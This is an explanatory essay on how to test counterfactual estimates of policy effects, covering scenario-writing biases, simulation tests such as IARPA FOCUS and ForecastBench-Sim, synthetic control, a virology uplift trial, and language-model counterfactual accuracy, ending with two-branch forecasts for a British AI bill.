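Working through many scenarios may not make experts more careful. In an experiment described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock asked people to consider whether Canada would hold together or break up, and then to work through more detailed scenarios leading to each result. Afterwards they gave higher probabilities to many of the possibilities they had imagined, so their probabilities for mutually exclusive futures added up to more than 100%. The effect was stronger among the "foxes", Tetlock's name for people who draw on many ideas and distrust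 grand theories. Foxes were the better forecasters in his other studies, but their willingness to entertain ideas seems to have hurt them here.

Rescaling probabilities that add up to more than 100% does not fully correct them. Someone who gives 60% to Canada holding together and 70% to it breaking up can rescale these to 46% and 54%. But if the story about the breakup was longer and more exciting, it probably inflated its estimate more than the other story did, and rescaling does not remove that difference. It is safer to collect the probabilities before anyone reads the stories, and to describe the futures with and without the action in equal detail.

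AI can now write such stories for each reader separately. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built a system that asks people about their lives and then helps them write about how a policy failure would affect them. They tested it in two randomised experiments, one about cuts to science funding (1,007 people) and one about a cyberattack on satellites (894 people). In each experiment, a third of the participants wrote about the policy failure with the system for six or seven minutes, a third read a story by an expert, and a third used the system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity.

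| Effect of the personalised story, in standard deviations | Science funding | Satellites |
|---|---|---|
| How close the risk feels, compared with the expert's story | 0.36 | 0.38 |
| How close the risk feels, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with the expert's story | 0.16 | 0.54 |
| Policy attitudes, compared with irrelevant writing | 0.10 (could be chance) | 0.67 |

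If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.54 means that the average person who wrote a personalised story was more supportive of satellite security than about 71% of those who read the expert's story. The effect on attitudes was much weaker for science funding, perhaps because people already had firmer opinions about it. The comparison with the experts doesn't isolate the effect of personalisation, because in the first experiment the expert's story was about a girl whose cancer was cured, while the system's was about a 14-month wait for a doctor.

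Immediately after the task, Ashkinaze and colleagues asked participants how close the risk felt and what they supported. They did not test whether participants had become better at judging how likely the event was, or whether the consequences that the system predicted were realistic. Some participants thought the consequences were unrealistic, and 37% of substantive complaints about the satellite stories were about implausibility. Yet those stories changed attitudes more than the ones about science funding did. The system could presumably make an invented risk feel close too, and its creators warn of this.

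A feeling of closeness may still be useful to an analyst. Some participants realised for the first time how many of their daily payments relied on satellites, and a discovery like that could add a missing step to a causal chain. But about 17% of the complaints in the satellite experiment were that the story described the disruption without explaining how an attack caused it or how policy could prevent it. Such a story can make readers fear the future without the action but give them no idea how much difference the action would make.

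## Testing counterfactual estimates

Anyone can check a forecast about 2030 by waiting until 2030, but waiting doesn't settle what a law changed, because no one can observe what would have happened without it. *What Went Wrong?* (2020), an essay on American relations with China, describes counterfactual claims as impossible to prove but indispensable.

Analysts can learn little about the risk of rare events even from the scenario that actually happens. Suppose one analyst puts the yearly risk of a catastrophe under a new law at 0.3% and another puts it at 1% (invented figures). Ten years without a catastrophe would be only (0.997/0.99)¹⁰, or 1.07, times as likely under the first estimate as under the second. Someone who initially considered the two estimates equally likely to be right would then favour the first by only 52 to 48.

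Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, measured only beliefs. They interviewed 15 experts, sorted American opinion on China into four schools, and estimated how each school would revise five forecasts if history had gone differently. If Taiwan had prepared its defences better, for example, the school most worried about China would lower its probability of Chinese military aggression within ten years from 39% to 32%. The researchers consider such changes small, and conclude that many supposed turning points were not really turning points. But a policy that really cut the risk of war by 7 percentage points would be an enormous success. The figures are also the researchers' own interpretation of what each school believes, so they can't show whether any school is right.

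### Worlds that can run twice

In a simulation, a researcher can save the state of the simulated world, change one decision and run it again. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, used this method to test counterfactual judgement in a programme called FOCUS, planned to start in July 2018 (Intelligence Community News, *IARPA posts draft FOCUS BAA*). IARPA's *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* explains that hardly anyone had measured how accurate such judgements are, so agencies had little evidence that they were drawing the right lessons from past failures. IARPA had hundreds of people answer questions about how history in complex simulations would have differed if a certain actor had done something else on a certain date.

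Few results have been published. *A Crowd of 'Crowds Within'*, a poster by Widmer, Summerville and colleagues, gives some figures from an IARPA-funded competition. The poster does not name FOCUS, but the funder and the task match. Participants trained on one of five simulations, including the board game Stratego and the card game Hanabi, and worked in teams of three for 12 hours over six days. Each team answered 18 questions about three alternative histories. Participants first looked at similar past cases and the range of possible outcomes. They then listed at least five causes with the direction and size of each one's influence, made a forecast, discussed their disagreements and revised the forecast.

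The table shows how different ways of combining the forecasts changed the error, compared with a plain average. A minus sign means a smaller error.

| How the organisers combined the forecasts | Change in error |
|---|---|
| Included each person's earlier forecasts | −0.0066 |
| Favoured people who followed the procedure | −0.0052 |
| Favoured people who engaged more in discussion | −0.0047 |
| Favoured people with better numeracy and reasoning scores | −0.0023 |
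| Favoured people who felt confident | −0.0009 |
| Favoured people who were accurate about the original history | +0.0019 |
| Favoured people whose teammates had confidence in them | +0.0034 |

The differences look tiny, and the poster gives neither the average error nor any margin of uncertainty. It also compares ways of combining forecasts from people who all used the same procedure, so it can't show whether the procedure itself helped. The result for accuracy about the original history is intriguing because it suggests that people who know best what happened may not be the best judges of what would have happened, but a difference of 0.0019 is only weak evidence for this.

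Other accounts of the programme give even less evidence of accuracy. In *Developing an Adaptive Framework to Support Intelligence Analysis*, McDermott, Veinott and colleagues (2021) describe a five-stage method that another FOCUS team adapted to five sets of challenges, but their summary has no accuracy figures. IARPA claims, also without figures, that FOCUS helped analysts answer such questions correctly. Scoblic and colleagues write, again without figures, that research in simulated worlds supports the view that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities, so that things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time.

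DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, ran a similar test of social science methods. *DARPA Ground Truth* explains that teams of researchers collected data from simulations. The organisers knew the true causes in each simulation because they could compare its computer code with a causal diagram. A test like this could show whether an analyst tends to identify the right causal links. In *The simulation manifesto*, Lustick and Tetlock (2021) call for better simulations that replay history, so that governments can forecast how their policies would affect threats such as pandemics and sneak attacks.

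*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests AI models as forecasters using Freeciv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations found cities, develop technology and fight. The model reads a report on the world at turn 60 and predicts, for instance, whether a civilisation will have more than 25 cities at turn 240. For a counterfactual question, the researchers copy the saved game, change one thing and let the copy run. They can then score a forecast of the interventional probability, P(R | do(a)), against what happened in the copy.

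Lee and his co-authors tried two changes, making a civilisation a republic and giving it 500 gold. On average, each of the nine AI models in the main comparison predicted the new outcome more accurately when it took the change into account. In a separate check, another model, Claude Opus 4.5, had an average squared error of 0.169 on ordinary questions, 0.165 when the question included a condition that changed nothing, and 0.360 when it included the switch to a republic. Lee and his co-authors take the jump as evidence that the model was reacting to the change and not just to the word "if". But its predictions about the switch were poor, since answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would give an error of 0.25. Lee and his co-authors describe these trials as demonstrations, not a full test.

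People have not shown much skill at this game yet. Ten participants answered 24 ordinary questions, with no changes to the world, and their combined forecasts had an error of 0.154. That is slightly worse than the 0.152 they would have scored by spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers.

Running each branch once produces a single outcome, which isn't enough to estimate a probability. Lee and his co-authors suggest running the same starting world many times, but measuring small effects takes a lot of runs. If a policy lowers a risk from 10% to 7%, measuring the difference to within one percentage point, with 95% confidence, takes about 6,000 independent runs of each branch.

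Skill in games may also fail to transfer to real events. Across 30 AI models, rankings on the ordinary Freeciv questions had a correlation of 0.43 with rankings on a benchmark of real events, which suggests some common skill. But Freeciv's players follow fixed rules, while the errors in the chip export estimates came mainly from misjudging what Beijing would decide. I would trust a method more if it did well in simulations, but only a little more if the real question depended on what a few officials decided.

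### A stand-in for the missing future

Synthetic control estimates what would have happened in a country or state if it had not adopted a policy. The analyst combines several countries or states that did not adopt the policy into a weighted average that resembles the one that did.

Abadie, Diamond and Hainmueller used the method in a well-known study of 2010. In 1988 Californians voted for Proposition 99, which raised the tax on cigarettes by 25 cents a pack and paid for campaigns against smoking. The study went through these steps:

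1. Choose an outcome with a long record, here cigarette sales per person since 1970.
2. Remove places that took similar action. This left 38 other states.
3. Find weights, none of them negative and adding up to 1, that make the mix match California before the law, both in cigarette sales and in things that predict them, such as income and prices. Utah received about a third of the weight, and Nevada, Montana, Colorado and Connecticut shared the rest.
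4. Follow California and the mix after the law takes effect. The gap between them is the estimated effect.
5. Repeat the calculation for each of the other 38 states, pretending that it had passed the law.

By 2000, after California's tobacco-control law, Californians were each buying about 26 fewer packs of cigarettes a year than predicted by a weighted mix of other states. The same test was run on 38 other states, pretending that each had passed the law. None showed as large a gap relative to how well its mix had fitted beforehand. If the law had no effect and the state that passed it had been chosen at random, the probability that California would have ranked first is 1 in 39, or 2.6%.

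The method works only if the law did not affect cigarette sales in the other states. If many Californians had driven to Nevada for cheaper cigarettes, recorded sales would have fallen in California and risen in the mix of other states, and the estimate of the law's effect would have been too high.

The method can't show whether a law prevents AI catastrophes, because every country's record shows zero catastrophes in every year. Any mix of other countries fits perfectly, and the gap between the country and its mix stays at zero whether or not the law works. Using less serious incidents would avoid this problem, but a law's effects on other countries could still distort the estimate. In an invented example, Britain and its mix each have 100 AI incidents a year. A British law then makes companies improve their models worldwide, and incidents fall to 70 in Britain and 75 in the mix. The estimated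 effect would be five British incidents prevented, when the law actually prevented 30.

The United States poses a further problem. A weighted average can't exceed its largest member, so no mix of other countries could match the 50 notable models that Stanford HAI counted there in 2025, when China came second with 30. Comparison countries are also scarce in general, and the EU's AI Act removes 27 of them from the pool. With only ten left, the test using pretend laws could not give a probability below 1 in 11.

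The method could still work for intermediate outcomes that countries record regularly and that mostly stay within their borders:

- how quickly hospitals fix known software flaws, after a law on cyber defence
- losses per person from scams that use cloned voices, after a rule for banks
- the delay between a model's American launch and its local one, after a market-access rule

Investment in AI companies would be a worse choice, although the data are good, because money that moved from a regulated country to one of the comparison countries would count twice, as a loss for the regulated country and a gain for the comparison mix.

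### Scoring the parts that events can check

Analysts can also test one link of the chain at a time. In a 2025 laboratory trial, novices attempted virus-related tasks with or without AI. This is a rare case in which forecasters predicted the results for both groups and researchers then observed both. The earlier account of the trial gave the median forecasts for all forecasters combined. Parry and colleagues also break the forecasts down by type of expert, which shows something that can't be seen in the combined medians.

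| Who | Success with internet only | Success with AI as well | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

The 30 biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the superforecasters and the virologists. The virologists were far too optimistic about novices, but they were only slightly further off than the superforecasters on the effect of AI. This comparison is rough because it subtracts medians, and the result can differ from the median of each person's own difference. An analyst who needs a counterfactual effect should score the difference as well as the two levels, because someone can misjudge both branches by the same amount and still get the effect right.

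The trial was also too small to measure the effect precisely. Its percentages correspond to five successes out of 76 people without AI and four out of 77 with it. The usual approximation, which is crude for such small numbers, puts the 95% range for the effect at about −9 to +6 percentage points. This result is strong evidence against an effect of 15 points but much weaker evidence against one of 8 points.

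Parry and colleagues also checked whether people's accuracy in forecasting the trial was related to their estimates of the yearly risk of a large human-caused epidemic. The 15 people who predicted the trial best gave a median estimate of 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for everyone. But the middle half of those 15 estimates ranged from 0.01% to 0.725%, a more than seventyfold spread. The risk also depends on how many people would try to start an epidemic and whether anyone would stop them, which a trial of novices in a laboratory does not measure.

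After seeing the results, six of the 15 lowered their risk estimate, eight kept it and one raised it. Their median fell to 0.10%. These revisions went in the direction one would expect from disappointing results for AI, but no epidemic data exist to show whether they were the right size.

The median forecaster in the survey expects 7% of novices with AI to succeed if the trial is repeated with 2026 models, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters also estimated the risk if half the novices succeeded, with a median of 1.3%. The middle half of the forecasts for 2026 runs from 6% to 7.5%, a difference of about one person in a group of 77. Another trial of that size could therefore show that all of these forecasts were wrong, but not which was closest.

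### Asking a language model

Language models can produce policy counterfactuals in seconds, which makes them appealing where experts are slow or expensive. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (He, 2026) tested four models on 40 past policies from 11 countries, each with a published study of its effect. For 26 policies, the question was whether an outcome would have increased, decreased or not changed significantly if the government had not acted. The other 14 had yes-or-no questions. Each model answered every question ten times with each of five prompts, for 8,000 answers in all.

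The models answered 79.6% of the questions correctly, but that figure overstates their ability. They scored 98.7% on the 14 yes-or-no questions, where the correct answer was always "no", so always answering "no" would have scored 100%. They scored 69.3% on the 26 harder questions. "No significant change" was never the correct answer to those, so guessing among the other options would have got about half of them right.

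| Prompt | All 26 questions | The 8 counterintuitive ones |
|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 72% | 70% |
| "You are an experienced econometrician" | 53% | 65% |
| Think step by step | 93% | 84% |
| List causes and confounders first | 94% | 85% |
| Some analysts believe the policy had no effect | 34% | 42% |

A case counted as counterintuitive if its finding contradicted what an informed layperson would expect. In one such case, Israeli day-care centres fined parents for collecting their children late, and more parents came late. The models got this case right only 39% of the time. They did slightly worse on a case about American laws that let people carry concealed guns. A synthetic control study found that these laws increase violent crime.

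Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases and 13.8 on the counterintuitive ones. He concludes that the models' reasoning only partly overcomes their first intuition. That may be true, but averaged over all prompts, the models were no more accurate on the obvious cases (68%) than on the counterintuitive ones (69%), which is odd if intuition was the main problem. Some models may have misread the question. Smoking would have increased without California's tobacco programme, but a model that answers "decrease" may be correctly describing what the programme did. Step-by-step reasoning would help to catch that mistake.

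The best model, GPT-5.2, got 94% of the harder questions right and GPT-4.1 got 52%, so the average is a poor guide to what a good model can do. Asking repeatedly and taking the majority answer barely helped, because the models tended to repeat the same mistakes. A bigger worry for AI policy is that He deliberately chose studies famous enough to be in the training data, which can't include the measured effect of a law that hasn't passed yet. The formula also needs the size of an effect, which is much more than its direction.

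*Informing AI Policy Assessment using Large-Scale Simulation of Interventions* (Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues, 2026) scores written scenarios to estimate how much policy measures would reduce harm. The scenarios are short, set in the United States about five years ahead, and describe AI causing political manipulation, unemployment or sensational news. A language model rewrites each scenario as if certain measures were in force, such as a requirement that publishers disclose their use of AI. Another model rates the severity of the harm and the number of people affected, on scales from 1 to 5, before and after the rewrite. A search program repeats this for many combinations of measures, since the 31 proposals on political manipulation alone allow more than 2 billion. It weighs the drop in harm alongside cost and public support.

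The harm scores were checked only against people's opinions. For 18 scenarios, the model's severity ratings correlated at 0.79 with those of 109 members of the public. In an earlier and larger set of scenarios, the human raters hardly agreed with one another. Barnett and colleagues state that they measure perceived harm, not actual harm, and offer the method as one that uses few resources to pick proposals for proper study. It could serve that purpose, but it can't supply the effectiveness factor in a causal chain, because no score was compared with the actual effects of any policy.

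One result makes me doubt the scores even as a rough guide. When the program was set only to reduce harm, it chose 11 measures on average and severity fell by 1.76 points. When it was set to give harm, cost and public support equal weight, it usually chose a single measure, and severity still fell by 1.28. One measure may achieve almost three-quarters of the reduction that 11 do, or a model told to include a policy in a story may write a story in which the policy works. Rewriting the scenarios with an irrelevant policy, such as a new parking rule, would help show which explanation is right, as would running the method on the day-care fines to check whether the parents in the story start arriving on time.

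### Predictions for both branches

The easiest test requires analysts to write down, before the government decides, what they expect to happen by certain dates if the action goes ahead and if it doesn't. For the British AI bill, a record might look like this (the probabilities are invented).

| Prediction | By the end of | With the bill | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| British officials test every leading American model before its launch in Britain | 2028 | 70% | 35% |
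| A leading company keeps a new model out of Britain for at least six months | 2028 | 20% | 8% |
| A company changes or delays a model because of a British test | 2029 | 40% | 15% |
| Another G20 government passes a law requiring such tests | 2029 | 30% | 24% |

Each row checks a different part of the estimate: access, relocation, effectiveness and imitation. The record should also define its terms, for instance by listing which companies count as "leading", and name someone other than the analyst to decide what came true.

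If the bill passes and officials fail to get access to every model, the analyst's 70% forecast has a squared error of 0.49, and a critic's 40% forecast has 0.16. The forecast for the vote result that did not happen can't be scored, so an analyst could exaggerate it without penalty. Recording forecasts for both results while the vote is still uncertain removes most of the temptation, because either forecast might be the one scored. Critics should also record forecasts for both results.

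An alarming incident before the vote would be a confounder here too, so the record should give separate probabilities for futures with and without one.

Forecasts about a single vote are little evidence of an analyst's skill. If the same analysts recorded forecasts with and without government action for 20 decisions in different countries, some governments would act and others would not, so both kinds of forecast could be scored. The scores would show whether the analysts tend to expect too much of laws or too little of governments that don't pass them.

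The analyst's last step is to record how the results will change the main estimate. An analyst who thinks the bill would lower the risk by 0.4 percentage points might write that the figure will drop to 0.1 if officials still lack access at the end of 2028, and rise to 0.6 if a company has changed a model by then. Without such a rule, an analyst whose predictions all fail can still claim in 2029 that the bill is working as expected.
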